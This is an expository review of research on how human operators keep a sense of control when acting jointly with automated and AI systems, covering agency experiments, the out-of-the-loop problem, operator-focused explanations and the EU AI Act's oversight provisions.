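# Explanations that support a human operator's sense of control in joint action with AI

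## What a sense of control is, and what automation does to it

A sense of control is the experience of being in command of how an action unfolds and ends. It differs from actual control, which is a person's ability to change the outcome in the direction they intend. The two usually go together when someone acts alone with a simple tool, but a person can more easily have one without the other when a machine does part of the work. This is why the sense of control concerns designers of cars, aircraft, robots and, lately, AI agents.

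*Rethinking personhood and agency* points out that people can feel in control when they are not, and can fail to feel in control when they are a central cause of what happens. Both can happen to a driver who is behind a slow lorry on a motorway with her car's driving assistant on. Without being asked, the car indicates, changes lanes and starts to overtake. (Automatic lane changing has reached ordinary Volkswagens, according to Carscoops' *Your New VW Can Change Lanes On Its Own Like A Tesla* (2026).) Her hands are on the wheel and a firm turn would have kept the car in its lane, yet she feels like a passenger. If instead she had just decided to overtake when the car moved, and the assistant would have ignored her steering, she might well feel that she did it, even though she had no power over it.

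Which part of the driving the car takes over also matters. Merat, Seppelt and colleagues (2018), in *The "Out-of-the-Loop" concept in automated driving*, describe driving as a set of nested control loops. The innermost loop, holding speed and lane position, runs from moment to moment. Manoeuvres such as lane changes come every few seconds or minutes, and route choices come less often. A car that only keeps its lane relieves the driver of the innermost loop, while one that decides to overtake also makes a choice she would normally make.

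### The parts of the sense of agency

The driver in this example is an operator, a person who acts with, supervises or instructs a system while it is working. She and the car are engaged in joint action, meaning that two or more agents coordinate their actions in space and time to bring about a change in the world. *What is new with Artificial Intelligence?* (2022), a review by French cognitive scientists and aerospace researchers, defends the choice to apply this term to machines, arguing that systems which form their own decision rules behave more like partners than tools.

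Psychologists treat the sense of control as part of the sense of agency, which is the experience of controlling one's actions and, through them, events in the world. In an example from *Reconceptualizing the sense of agency*, someone who flips a switch and sees the room brighten feels that they made the light come on. *Judgement and the Feeling of Agency When Instructing a Computer to Act* (2026) notes that research on human-computer interaction often uses "agency" and "control" interchangeably, but the philosopher Elisabeth Pacherie, whose analysis the French review follows, treats control as one component of the sense of agency among others. A person can have a sense of intending an action, of initiating it and of controlling it as it proceeds, and these can occur separately. For example, someone may start an action and then feel that they have lost control of it when something unexpected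 happens.

In the unrequested lane change, the intention and the start came from the car, and the driver had control only over the rest of the manoeuvre. The review therefore concentrates on that component whenever a system makes the decisions.

*The experience of agency in human-computer interactions* (Limerick, Coyle and Moore, 2014) distinguishes the feeling of agency, an unreflective experience of causing something, from the judgement of agency, a conclusion a person reaches by considering who caused it. The driver might have the feeling as the car moves and make the judgement only when a passenger asks whether she meant to do that.

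### From intention to effect

A person forms an intention, acts on it and observes an effect. The sense of agency depends on how well these steps connect, and it draws on evidence from before and after the action.

The better-known account, the comparator model, explains the sense of agency by what happens after an action. According to this model, the motor system sends a command to the muscles and also predicts the sensations that should follow. The brain then compares the prediction with the signals that arrive. A match produces a sense of agency, and a mismatch weakens it. In one experiment that Limerick and colleagues describe, people moved a cursor with a joystick while the computer bent its path. Once the deviation passed 50 degrees, they attributed their own movements to another agent. Longer delays between an action and its effect also tend to weaken the sense of agency.

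Wen, Kuroki and Asama (2019) argue in *The Sense of Agency in Driving Automation* that the comparator model explains control over one's own body better than control over outside events. They cite an experiment in which people watched another person's movements and felt an illusory sense of agency over them because they had heard instructions describing each movement just before it happened. The observers had issued no motor command, so there was no motor prediction to match. Wen and colleagues suggest that something similar holds in an assisted car, whose motion rarely fits the driver's sensory predictions exactly. In their view, the driver's sense of control probably depends on a higher-level comparison between the car's movement and the driver's intention. If they are right, an explanation could support that sense of control by changing what the driver expects the car to do, even though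 it cannot change how the steering wheel feels.

The other source of the feeling precedes the action. *What is new with Artificial Intelligence?* reviews experiments in which researchers flashed a prime too faintly or briefly for people to notice, then had them select a key to press. When the prime matched the required key, people reported more control over the effect that followed, and later work attributed this to the action being easier to select. In a study that varied both the prime and the effect, people felt more in control after an easy choice than after a hard one, but only when the effect was unexpected. Having a choice also matters. In another experiment, participants reported the strongest agency when they had the most options and the weakest when they had only one.

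Automation can disrupt every step in this chain. When a system selects the action, the operator has nothing to select. If the system also carries out the action, the operator issues no motor command from which to predict the effect. The effect may then come late or in a form the operator did not expect.

### An autopilot with four settings

The experiment that most later work cites comes from the French aerospace laboratory ONERA. Berberian, Sarrazin and colleagues (2012), in *Automation Technology and Sense of Control*, asked 13 people with no flying expertise to supervise a simulated aircraft. On each trial, the system detected another aircraft on the flight path. The researchers varied which of the remaining steps the participant did and which the system did: choosing a new heading, setting it on the autopilot and engaging it.

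| Level of automation | Chooses the heading | Sets it | Engages it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full operator control | Operator | Operator | Operator |
| Automatic decision | System | Operator | Operator |
| Automatic decision and setting | System | System | Operator |
| Full automatic control | System | System | System |

On every trial, a message appeared 750, 1,500 or 2,250 milliseconds after engagement to show whether the manoeuvre had resolved the conflict, and participants estimated the delay. The estimate was an indirect measure of agency because people tend to perceive a voluntary action and its effect as closer in time than they were, which is called intentional binding. After each block of nine trials, participants also rated from 0 to 3 how strongly they felt they had caused the avoiding manoeuvre.

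With each step up in automation, participants estimated longer delays and gave lower ratings. The effects were large. Partial eta squared, roughly the share of otherwise unexplained variation associated with the level of automation, was 0.69 for the delay estimates and 0.79 for the ratings. Within individuals, the two measures were strongly correlated, averaging −0.84, although each person's correlation rests on only four data points.

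Participants always judged the same interval, from engagement to feedback, and in the first three conditions they made the same final key press. Yet how long the delay seemed depended on who had chosen and set the heading beforehand. This fits the idea that the sense of agency depends partly on selecting and preparing an action.

At the shortest delay, however, automation had no significant effect on the estimates, and Berberian and colleagues could only suggest that binding appears within a time window that varies from task to task. The ratings may also exaggerate differences between conditions. Wen and colleagues warn that people who notice that an experiment has several conditions tend to give each a different score, even if their experience barely differs. And because the researchers varied automation by taking real work away from the participants, felt and actual control fell together.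 A designer therefore cannot tell from this result what would happen if the operator kept the same powers and the system merely became easier or harder to understand.

Later studies mostly agree that people feel less sense of agency when more is automated. Zanatto, Chattington and Noyes (2021), in *Human-machine sense of agency*, found the strongest intentional binding, an indirect measure of the sense of agency, when automation intervened least and participants had the lightest mental workload. In three experiments on risk-taking, Chen and Zhang (2025), in *The Impact of Automation on Risk-Taking*, found that participants' sense of agency was lower when the level of automation was higher, but higher when the automation was more reliable.

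### Sharing a joystick with a robot

Berberian's participants handed over whole steps of a task. In assistive robotics, person and machine often steer at the same moment, an arrangement called shared autonomy. Collier, Narayan and Admoni (2025), in *The Sense of Agency in Assistive Robotics Using Shared Autonomy*, had 24 people guide a robot arm towards an object with a joystick while software blended their commands with its own:

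executed command = α × robot's command + (1 − α) × operator's command

When α was 0, the operator alone determined the direction of movement, and when α was 1, the software did, taking the arm straight to the object. Each participant completed a rated grasp at α values of 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 and 1 without knowing the setting, then answered four questions, such as whether they felt they were causing the movement they saw.

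Scores on all four questions fell as α rose. Scores at 0 and 0.25 did not differ reliably, nor did those at 0.75 and 1, so most of the decline occurred between 0.25 and 0.75. Limerick and colleagues review an earlier experiment with assisted mouse pointing that found a similar pattern, in which binding persisted under mild assistance but dropped significantly at medium and high levels. A little assistance apparently reduces operators' sense of control very little.

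When α = 1, the joystick still controlled the arm's speed, and the arm moved only while the participant pushed the joystick. Participants could therefore stop the robot whenever they liked, but they still gave low scores. The questions were about the movement, not the power to stop it, so the scores don't measure actual control. They do suggest that being able to stop a machine isn't enough to make people feel in charge of what it is doing.

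Collier and colleagues also found that higher agency scores were associated with longer, less efficient paths (r = 0.52). However, that figure pools all five settings, and α affected both quantities, so the correlation does not mean that feeling in control makes operators steer badly. In some grasps at high α, the arm took close to the shortest path while the operator's score stayed above the neutral midpoint. Low scores were associated with a wide angle between the direction the operator commanded and the direction the arm took, much as the comparator model would predict. A robot could compute that angle continuously and use it as a rough warning that its operator is losing the feeling of control.

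When participants could set α themselves with a dial, α averaged at or near 0.5 in just over half the trials. The dial started at 0.5, and in two-thirds of trials participants didn't change it during the task, so the result is weak evidence of what people prefer. Collier and colleagues add that their findings may not carry over to disabled people, the main intended users of such robots.

Several experiments have found that assistance can raise the sense of agency when it improves performance, in some cases even while discarding part of what the operator commanded. "Fundamental" is therefore too strong a word for the trade-off between assistance and felt control that *Levels of shared autonomy in brain-robot interfaces* infers from the aircraft and robot experiments together.

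### Out of the loop

Losing the sense of control matters more because operators often lose the ability to step in as well. Human-factors researchers call this the out-of-the-loop performance problem. Operators who monitor an automated system instead of running it are slower to notice a failure, struggle to work out what state the system is in and have trouble taking over. Merat and colleagues trace the phrase to a 1972 patent for automated aircraft control, which described leaving the controller "out of the loop" as an option the system allowed.

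An operator is usually said to be out of the loop when they have lost one or more of the three levels of situation awareness: perceiving what is happening, understanding what it means and projecting what will come next. Gouraud, Delorme and Berberian (2017), in *Autopilot, Mind Wandering, and the Out of the Loop Performance Problem*, recount the crash of an Eastern Airlines L-1011 in clear weather. The crew could have corrected the aircraft's path, but they were absorbed by a red light in the cockpit and did not notice that the autopilot had disengaged and the aircraft was slowly descending.

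Operators may still fail to intervene when their hands are on the controls. Wen and colleagues cite a driving study in which the car's reminders got people to hold the wheel and watch the road, but some still failed to stop the car from hitting an obstacle.

The size of the problem varies with the setting. Merat and colleagues cautioned in 2018 that concrete evidence for it in road vehicles was still lacking. In a laboratory test reported in *Distinct oculomotor signatures for task disengagement and reduction in vigilance* (Ficarella, Maille and colleagues, 2026), 12 people watched a simplified autopilot display for about 90 minutes and approved or rejected its actions, which came 8 to 92 seconds apart. After longer gaps, people responded more slowly and their eyes explored the display less, but their accuracy stayed at about 90%. Such a delay is harmless in many jobs but could be harmful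 for a driver whose car is already moving into an occupied lane.

*Influence of levels of automation on the sense of agency* reports that researchers have proposed that operators lose the ability to control a system partly because they lose the feeling of control. This is plausible because people monitor events they control more closely than other events. But taking work away from operators also deprives them of information and practice, whatever they feel. Experiments that change the amount of automation change all of these factors at once, so the causal claim remains a hypothesis.

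Opacity is the other suspected cause. *Brain mechanisms of automated conflict avoidance simulator supervision* describes a relative consensus that automation harms the sense of agency largely because operators cannot see how a system reaches its decisions, though it concedes that the harm is not fully understood. The intention-to-effect chain suggests why opacity would have this effect. An operator who cannot anticipate the system's next move has no expectation to compare it with, so even a correct manoeuvre comes as a surprise. Gouraud and colleagues relate that power-plant operators told one researcher they generally avoided the higher levels of automation because they "don't know what it is doing".

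AI agents, which carry out many steps on a single instruction, make this worse. The driver can at least see the car leave its lane, but Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) point out in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* that an agent may edit or delete a file without any visible sign, and that it generates intermediate steps faster than its user can review them. They connect this to what the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge called an irony of automation in 1983: the more a system can do, the less prepared its operator is when it fails.

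*Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control* (2026) lists what an operator needs to supervise such a system: knowledge of its current state, its likely next actions and the limits of its competence, the authority to intervene, and enough time to do so. A well-chosen message can supply the knowledge, but it cannot give her the authority, and reading it uses some of the time she has to intervene. Designers therefore have to decide what a system should tell its operator so that she not only feels in control but can still change what happens.

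## How people come to feel in control of an action shared with a partner

The case for having a machine explain itself to its operator comes largely from research on people who act together. Two people carrying a sofa downstairs cannot read each other's thoughts, yet they usually manage it, and each may feel afterwards that they had some control over how it went. In *How does it feel to act together?*, Pacherie (2013) proposes an account of where that feeling comes from, and *What is new with Artificial Intelligence?* applies it to AI.

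### Predicting a partner

Pacherie expects that in joint action, as in solitary action, a person's sense of agency is stronger the better their predictions match what happens. But someone acting with a partner must predict the effects of the partner's actions and the combined result, as well as the effects of their own actions. The driver whose car starts to overtake has to predict what her braking would do, how the car is about to move, and where she would end up if she braked while it was pulling out.

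The combined prediction distinguishes partners from people who merely react to each other. Pacherie gives the example of a film in which two snipers hunt each other. Each anticipates the other closely, but they have no common goal. Partners must also track how their combined actions affect their shared goal and choose their next moves accordingly.

A partner's actions are harder to predict than one's own. A person has no direct access to a partner's intentions or motor commands and cannot feel what the partner's body feels, so they cannot check predictions about the partner as finely as predictions about themselves. Pacherie thinks this matters less than it seems to, because the sense of agency probably depends more on visible and audible effects, which both people can observe, than on bodily sensations.

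People also have many ways of becoming predictable to each other. People in neighbouring rocking chairs fall into the same rhythm without meaning to. Someone watching a familiar movement can use their own motor system to anticipate how it will end, and partners who have planned a task together know roughly what the other will do next. *Game theory and partner representation in joint action* (2022) presents a computational version of this account, in which each person has a "partner model" and two control loops that run at once, one for their own action and one for the joint action. It treats predicting the partner as an estimation problem, which better information would make easier.

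An AI system offers its operator few of these aids. It may have no body whose movements she could simulate, and she often has no part in its planning. Pacherie expects partners to have a weaker sense of agency when they have specialised roles, have rarely worked together or know little of the overall plan, and all three can be true of an operator and her system. The French reviewers therefore propose that the system tell her its intentions, from the overall goal down to the next step, information that a human partner conveys in other ways.

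### What a predictable partner changes

If this account is right, a partner's predictability should affect how much control people feel over a joint action. Bolt and Loehr tested this in a 2017 experiment that *What is new with Artificial Intelligence?* cites. Each participant produced sequences of tones with two partners, both secretly working with the researchers. One partner's timing was highly predictable and the other's was less so. Participants reported more shared control with the predictable partner, even after the researchers allowed for how accurately the participants performed and how much their own timing varied.

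The rating scale limits what this finding can show about operators. It ran from shared to independent control, so a higher score for sharing means that participants felt "we" controlled the tones, not that they felt more in command. The difference matters because a person can apparently have a strong sense of acting together while the partner sets the pace. *The Sense of Joint Agency in Joint Action*, a master's thesis, reports an experiment of the same design and another in which followers felt more joint agency, the experience that "we" did something, than leaders did.

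Predictability also improves performance. *The role of predictability in cooperative and competitive joint action* (2017) reports that people responded faster when their partner was predictable and slower when the partner was unpredictable. The results were similar when the researchers replaced the partner with a schematic hand, so people did not need subtle cues from a living person to benefit. Responding faster can give an operator more actual control, provided the system lets her respond.

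### Feeling in control of someone else's arms

When people act alone, accurate prediction is a fairly good sign of control, because they are mostly predicting the effects of their own choices. Pacherie points out that it is a less reliable sign in joint action, where someone may feel that they control a partner's behaviour merely because they can predict it. Knowing that they are not acting alone may weaken this feeling.

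In *Vicarious Agency*, Wegner, Sparrow and Winerman (2004) produced a feeling of control in people who had no control over the action. Each participant faced a mirror with their arms hidden under a smock. A helper stood behind them, out of sight, and reached forward through the sleeves, so the mirror showed the helper's arms where the participant's should have been. The helper followed recorded instructions to make gestures such as waving or giving the OK sign. Some participants heard the instructions through headphones, and others heard nothing.

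Participants rated how much control they felt over the arms and how strongly they felt they were willing the arms to move. On a scale from 1 to 7, the two ratings averaged 3.00 for those who heard the instructions and 2.05 for those who did not. In a second experiment, with 137 people, a voice in the headphones raised the average only when it previewed the movements correctly. The average was 2.46 with correct previews, 1.77 with incorrect ones and 1.74 with silence. Participants also found the arms more annoying after incorrect previews than after none.

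Timing also mattered. In the third experiment, hearing the instructions three seconds after the helper, when the movement was typically over, increased participants' felt control no more than hearing nothing. Hearing them three seconds before the helper increased it, but not reliably more than hearing them at the same time. To increase felt control, a system's message would presumably also have to be correct and arrive before the action.

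The effect was modest. Average ratings stayed below the middle of the scale, as one would expect of people who knew the arms belonged to someone else. Because participants might also have been trying to please the researchers, Wegner and colleagues looked for a bodily response, which is hard to fake. The helper snapped a rubber band against their own wrist before and after the movements, and only participants who had heard correct previews still showed a clear skin response to the second snap. This response was associated with how well people felt they could anticipate the arms, not with how much control they reported. It therefore supports an effect of prediction more clearly than an effect on felt control.

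Previews increased participants' feeling of control even though none of them could stop or redirect the arms. The French reviewers accept that an operator's feeling of control may also be illusory. They see a possible benefit in illusions that keep the operator engaged, but this benefit has to be weighed against the obvious ethical objection.

### From "we" to interference

Agency felt for another's action is one of several experiences that Silver and colleagues placed on a continuum in 2020, with cooperation as its main dimension. *What is new with Artificial Intelligence?* describes five positions:

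| Form of agency | What happens |
|---|---|
| We-agency | Partners share a goal and an identity, and the boundary between them blurs |
| Shared agency | Each partner keeps a distinct sense of "I did it" alongside "we did it" |
| Vicarious agency | A person wrongly credits themselves with the result of another's action |
| Violated agency | A person wrongly credits another with the result of their own action |
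| Interfered agency | The goals are unclear, or the other is unpredictable or uncooperative, and this disrupts the person's own agency |

The driver surprised by her car's lane change is close to the last position. The reviewers also cite experiments in which the mere presence of another person or a robot weakened people's sense of agency over events they fully controlled.

Silver and colleagues did not say where to place actions people take based on a machine's decision. The reviewers suggest that their place depends on how opaque the system is. An opaque system makes the operator's experience more like interference, and an explanation could make it more like shared agency again.

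This is a hypothesis about where operators would fall on the continuum, and the continuum suits it poorly because two of the middle positions are mistakes about who did what, not intermediate amounts of cooperation. An explanation that moved an operator step by step from interference to shared agency would take her through vicarious agency, where she credits herself with what the machine did. A designer who measured only whether she felt more agency could mistake that error for success.

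### Does it work with a machine?

The argument also assumes that a machine can take the human partner's place, which early experiments gave reason to doubt. In 2011, Obhi and Hall had pairs of people press a space bar together, which set off a tone after a delay. Only the person who moved first judged that they had caused the tone, but both showed equal intentional binding between the press and the tone.

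In a companion study, a computer took the partner's place. Le Besnerais, Moore and colleagues (2024) report in *Sense of agency in joint action* that binding disappeared for the computer's contribution and, more surprisingly, for the participant's own. They say Grynszpan and colleagues found the same pattern when participants moved linked handles and could feel the partner's force, as did Sahaï and colleagues when participants and machine partners responded to different stimuli.

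Opacity is unlikely to be the cause here, because helping to press a space bar involves no complicated reasoning by the computer. If people lose part of their sense of agency simply because their partner is a machine, explaining the machine's decisions may not restore it.

More recent results make that conclusion less certain. Woolford and Suzuki (2026), in *Intentional Binding Reflects Pair Dynamics and Sense of Agency*, physically coupled people's button presses to those of a person or a computer and found that the type of partner had no overall effect on binding. They conclude that binding mainly reflects how predictable the movements are. However, people who reported more agency showed stronger binding only when their partner was human.

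In *Investigating the role of sensorimotor versus contextual cues*, Navare, Hobbelink and colleagues (2026) had people work with a humanoid robot that another person moved, secretly in the first session and openly in the second. Participants judged the delays after their own actions and the robot's actions similarly, whether or not they believed the robot was running a program. Navare and colleagues infer that human-like movement may be enough to produce joint agency. However, finding no difference is weaker evidence than finding one, and an exploratory analysis of brain activity suggested that people disengaged earlier from the robot than from a human partner.

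In *Minimal conditions for the emergence of a vicarious sense of agency*, Roselli, Navare and colleagues (2026) tested how little people need to see a machine do to feel a sense of agency over its action. They built a "ghost button" that sank on a computer's command with nothing touching it, followed 250 milliseconds later by a tone. The 41 people included in the analysis judged the tone to come about 88 milliseconds earlier when the button had moved than when the tone came on its own. In a separate experiment, the shift was about 105 milliseconds for people who pressed a button themselves.

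An early brain response to the tone shrank when people pressed the button themselves, but it did not reliably shrink when the button moved by itself. Roselli and colleagues conclude that the agency people feel for a machine's actions depends less on motor prediction than on a later comparison between what they expected and what they observed. This would support the case for explanations, which work by changing expectations. The evidence is tentative, partly because noise from the button remained in the brain recordings.

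Whether the ghost button produced a sense of agency at all is also debatable. In the comparison condition nothing preceded the tone, so the button's movement may only have helped people predict when the tone would come. Roselli and colleagues reply that two outside events usually seem further apart in time, even when one causes the other. The team did not ask participants how much control they felt, because it thought the question would be strange when another agent had acted. Wegner and colleagues, however, had asked participants how much control they felt over another person's arms.

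An earlier experiment by Roselli's group may be more relevant to software. The binding effect occurred when a small robot produced a tone by moving physically, but not when it did so by sending a wireless command. An AI agent editing a file is more like the robot sending a wireless command, so its operator may need some perceptible sign that it is acting, as well as an explanation of why.

### The argument without we-agency

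Le Besnerais and colleagues think researchers should give up the idea of we-agency until there is better evidence for it. One of them, Bruno Berberian, ran the autopilot experiment and co-wrote the French review, so the objection comes partly from within the same research programme.

Le Besnerais and colleagues focus on the claim that a person's own sense of agency is replaced by a sense of the group's agency. If that happened, ratings of self-agency should fall while joint agency remains. In one study, people performed the same movements in synchrony, which should blur the boundary between them. They felt that they influenced each other, but their ratings of self-agency did not fall. In another study, ratings of individual and joint control rose and fell together. However, members of a string quartet described music that changed direction without anyone having planned it. The researchers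 who interviewed them interpreted this as we-agency, while Le Besnerais and colleagues interpret it as a loss of any sense of agency.

Questions about control become ambiguous when two people act together. Pacherie discusses an experiment in which pairs rotated a pole together and each person rated their control from 0 to 100. On average, the two ratings added up to more than 100. Participants may have overestimated their own control, or they may have been partly rating the pair's control.

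Le Besnerais and colleagues propose replacing we-agency with a sense of "joint agencies", in which each partner feels agency for their own actions and for the other's, and the two feelings depend on each other. This would explain why a machine partner reduced binding for the participant's own actions as well as the machine's. They also drop shared agency as a separate state, because if a sense of "I did it" merely coexisted with "we did it", it should have survived the change of partner.

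Most of this doesn't weaken the case for explanations. That case depends on predictability strengthening the operator's sense of control, and neither Bolt and Loehr's result nor Wegner's requires people's identities to merge. The continuum loses its most cooperative end, but an operator has little reason to want to reach it, because she has to notice when the machine is wrong and act against it. That would presumably be harder if she no longer distinguished its actions from her own. If the two feelings do depend on each other, an unpredictable system might even weaken her sense of agency over the parts of the task she still performs herself.

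The claim about opacity has weaker support, because none of these experiments gave people a machine's reasons. Wegner's participants heard which movement was coming, Bolt and Loehr's had a partner who kept steady time, and Roselli's saw a button go down. The results support telling an operator what is about to happen, correctly and early enough, much more than they support telling her how the system reached its decision.

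## How explanations for an operator differ from those for debugging or audit

Research on explainable AI has mostly tried to explain how systems reach decisions. Engineers need to know this to repair a system, and auditors need to know it to judge whether a system is safe or fair. An operator more often needs to know what the system is about to do and whether to let it.

### One event, three explanations

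A driving scene from *People Attribute Purpose to Autonomous Vehicles When Explaining Their Behavior* (Gyevnar, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) shows how explanations for an operator differ from those for debugging or audit. A car is passing a row of parked vehicles when a ball rolls into the road. The car brakes sharply, and a child comes out from behind a truck. Suppose the car was travelling at 40 km/h with its driving assistant on and stopped about 1.6 seconds after it began to brake. The explanations below are invented but contain the sort of detail each recipient would want.

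An engineer who is checking the software might read this:

> The camera system classified the object as a ball (probability 0.81). The prediction module then raised the probability that a pedestrian would follow from 0.02 to 0.37, which took the expected cost of driving on above the threshold for emergency braking. The planner set a target deceleration of 7 m/s². The camera system detected the child 0.6 seconds later. If it had classified the ball as litter, the planner would have set a target of only 2 m/s² until the child appeared.

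An auditor would need something else:

> The assistant was operating within its approved conditions, in daylight on a dry urban road and below the speed limit. The car was running the approved software version. The safety case requires emergency braking when a pedestrian is likely to enter the road, and the car stopped within 9 metres. The driver had her hands on the wheel and did not override the system. The event log is complete and includes the messages the car displayed to her.

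The driver gets one message as the car brakes and another once it has stopped:

> Braking: child may follow ball.

> Moving off when road is clear. Hold brake to stay.

The first message comes too late to give her any control over the braking, because she would need much of those 1.6 seconds just to react. It might stop her from pressing the accelerator in alarm. The second message gives her more actual control because it describes something the car has not yet done and how she can prevent it.

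The engineer's version would take the driver far longer to read than the braking lasted, and it contains nothing about when the car will move again. The driver's messages would not help the engineer work out which component to change, and they would not satisfy the auditor, who needs evidence that they were true. The auditor also needs to know that the driver received them, because that affects whether the driver could have acted differently.

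| | Debugging | Audit | Operation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recipient | Engineer | Regulator, certifier or accident investigator | Person driving, supervising or instructing the system |
| Moment | During testing or after a failure | Before approval, or after a complaint or accident | Before and during the action |
| Question | What in the system produced this behaviour? | Did the system meet the rules, and who is responsible? | What will it do next, and should I let it? |
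| Content | Inputs, internal values and thresholds | Records, software versions, test results and duties | Next action, goal, doubts and ways to intervene |
| Time available | Hours or weeks | Weeks or months | From under a second to several minutes |
| Test of success | The engineer finds and corrects the fault | The auditor can verify the account and defend a verdict | The operator anticipates the system, intervenes in time and feels about as much control as she has |

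### Whom explainable AI has served

According to *What is new with Artificial Intelligence?*, the demand for explainable AI has come mainly from ethics and certification, so its purpose has been to give society confidence in algorithms rather than to help users work with them. The review found little research on what information operators need to use a system effectively, understand it and accept it.

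Le Guillou, Prévot and Berberian (2023), in *Trusting Artificial Agents*, call this missing subject "operational XAI" (explainable AI). They accept that causal explanations, which trace a decision to its causes, help a system gain public and institutional acceptance. For the operator, they propose intention-based explanations, which are messages about what the system is going to do or what goal it is pursuing. They tested these in a cooperative cooking game.

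Le Guillou and colleagues also want explanations to be short. They object to an earlier proposal by human-factors researchers that artificial agents should reveal a great deal about their intentions, tasks, analysis and surroundings, because the agent would have to provide a lot of information and the operator would need a lot of attention to absorb it. Rescuers working with robots after an earthquake, for example, have to rely on rules of thumb about what the robots will do. A designer should therefore look for the least information that lets operators form such rules. Less information would also be easier to supply, because the AI techniques that perform best tend to be the hardest to explain.

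The two papers share an author, Bruno Berberian, and neither counts how many studies served each audience, so together they represent one informed opinion. That opinion is somewhat overstated, because Le Guillou and colleagues cite user studies of agents built to be transparent to their human partners, which shows that human-factors researchers were already working on the operator's problem.

The criticism applies better to explainable AI as computer scientists practise it. Gyevnar and colleagues, a different group that works on driving, report that most research on explanation algorithms concerns models trained on labelled examples, and that systems acting in changing surroundings have received much less attention. Researchers often judge an explanation only by its fidelity, or how closely it matches the algorithm. One popular tool, SHAP, assigns each input a share of the responsibility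 for an output. A survey found that researchers repeatedly apply it to autonomous driving, even though it offers no straightforward way to describe a car's goals.

Building public confidence can also conflict with helping the operator. The French reviewers cite research on recommendation systems in which explanations made the recommended items more persuasive and increased users' trust. A company that wants the public to accept its product may consider that a success. But a persuasive explanation of a wrong decision is a hazard for an operator, and the reviewers warn against explanations that merely look convincing enough for operators to accept whatever the algorithm proposes.

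### What people like in an explanation of driving

Gyevnar and colleagues compared three kinds of explanation. A mechanistic explanation cites what influenced an action beforehand, as in "the car stopped because it ran out of gas". A purposive one, which they call teleological, refers to a goal or intention. A counterfactual one describes how things could have turned out differently.

In the first study, 54 people each watched seven of 14 short overhead animations of traffic and wrote about the behaviour of one blue car. Separate prompts asked them to describe the car's actions, explain how the scene had influenced it, explain why it chose those actions to reach its goal, and suggest changes to the scene that would have made it act differently. In the second study, 382 other people rated the 986 answers that did more than describe. The researchers averaged the ratings for satisfaction, completeness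 and detail into a single quality score.

Counterfactual answers scored lowest. Compared with the counterfactual prompt, the mechanistic prompt raised quality by an estimated 0.10 (95% confidence interval 0.05 to 0.14) and the purposive prompt raised it by 0.09 (0.05 to 0.13). These effects are small, and purposive answers showed no advantage over mechanistic ones. The choice of prompt made even less difference to how much raters thought an explanation helped them judge when to trust the car.

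The case for explaining purposes rests mainly on a different analysis. Raters gave higher scores to answers they thought referred to the car's goals, desires or intentions, regardless of the prompt. These perceived references predicted quality and trust better than references to other road users or the road layout did. However, the same people judged both the content and the quality of each answer, so they may have seen more purpose in explanations they already liked.

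Telling the writers that the car drove itself made no detectable difference. Writers also mentioned purposes in 38% of their answers to the purely descriptive prompt, using phrases such as "in order to" or "wait to". An operator whose system gives no reason for its behaviour will presumably come up with one, and it may be wrong.

The participants in these studies were onlookers with nothing to steer. They could replay a finished scene or rate explanations of it at leisure, and the researchers did not measure felt or actual control. This matters because raters preferred longer explanations. The counterfactual answers averaged about 25 words, which take about ten seconds to speak at an ordinary pace, and the car in the ball scene would have been stationary for eight of those seconds.

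The result also applies to only one type of counterfactual. Gyevnar and colleagues prompted writers for answers such as "if the pedestrians were not crossing the road, the car would not have stopped", which identify a trigger. They point out that "if the car had not stopped, it would have run over the pedestrians" gives the car's reason for stopping, but they did not ask writers for this type.

### What the EU AI Act requires, and for whom

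European law also emphasizes public confidence. The European Commission's *AI Act* page presents the Act as a way to ensure that Europeans can trust AI. As an example of the problem, it describes a person who cannot find out whether a hiring or benefits decision treated them unfairly. But the Act also has rules to benefit the person operating the system.

Its main requirements for high-risk systems fall on providers, which develop systems or put them on the market, and on deployers, which use them professionally. Five provisions concern information or explanation:

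| Provision | Main recipient | What it requires | Applies from |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technical documentation (Article 11) | Authorities and certifying bodies | Evidence that the system complies | 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028 |
| Logging (Article 12) | Provider, deployer and authorities | An automatic record of events | 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028 |
| Information to deployers (Article 13) | The organisation that uses the system | Instructions covering its abilities, limits and oversight | 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028 |
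| Human oversight (Article 14) | The person who oversees the system | The means to understand, monitor, override and stop it | 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028 |
| Right to explanation (Article 86) | A person affected by a decision | An account of the system's role and the main elements of the decision | 2 August 2026 |

The 2027 date applies to uses listed in the Act's Annex III, such as recruitment and credit scoring, and the 2028 date applies to AI in regulated products, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Article 113* page. Lawmakers postponed both dates in July 2026. The reasons given in a recital of the amending regulation on EUR-Lex are late standards and the slow creation of national authorities.

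The right to explanation belongs to the person affected by a decision. Under the European Commission's text of *Article 86*, someone whom a decision affects significantly and, in their view, adversely can ask the deployer for "clear and meaningful explanations". BEUC, a European consumer organisation, argues in *Consumers right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026) that these explanations must enable people to challenge the decision. In recruitment, the right belongs to the rejected applicant, not the recruiter who uses the software. The article already applies, but the rules that classify a system as high-risk do not apply until December 2027, so it is unclear how much anyone can use it before then.

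The European Commission's text of *Article 14*, the provision for operators, requires the provider to enable the person overseeing a system to understand its capacities and limitations, notice anomalies and interpret its output correctly. That person must also be able to disregard or reverse the output, stop the system safely and stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output.

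Most of Article 14's requirements protect actual control, and the article does not mention the feeling of control. Its duty to make output interpretable fits a recruiter reading a score better than a driver whose car is changing lanes. It does not expressly require a system to announce its next action or its goal, although one could argue that an operator must know both to monitor a moving machine properly.

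Manufacturers have little official guidance on what would be enough to comply. A system that meets the EU's harmonised technical standards counts as complying with the requirements they cover, but the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025) timeline, updated in October 2026, lists only one such standard so far, on quality management.

The Act also affects the driver only indirectly. According to the law firm Squire Patton Boggs, AI safety components in cars that need type approval count as high-risk, but only certain provisions apply to them directly. The Future of Life Institute's copy of the amending regulation, the *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), shows that these provisions do not include human oversight. Instead, Article 109 of the *EU AI Act* requires the Commission to take the high-risk requirements "into account" when it writes certain rules for vehicles. Civil aviation has a similar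 arrangement, and the 2026 amendments moved machinery to the same group of products. For many machines that people act jointly with, what the operator is entitled to know will therefore depend on each industry's rules.

### Meaningful human control

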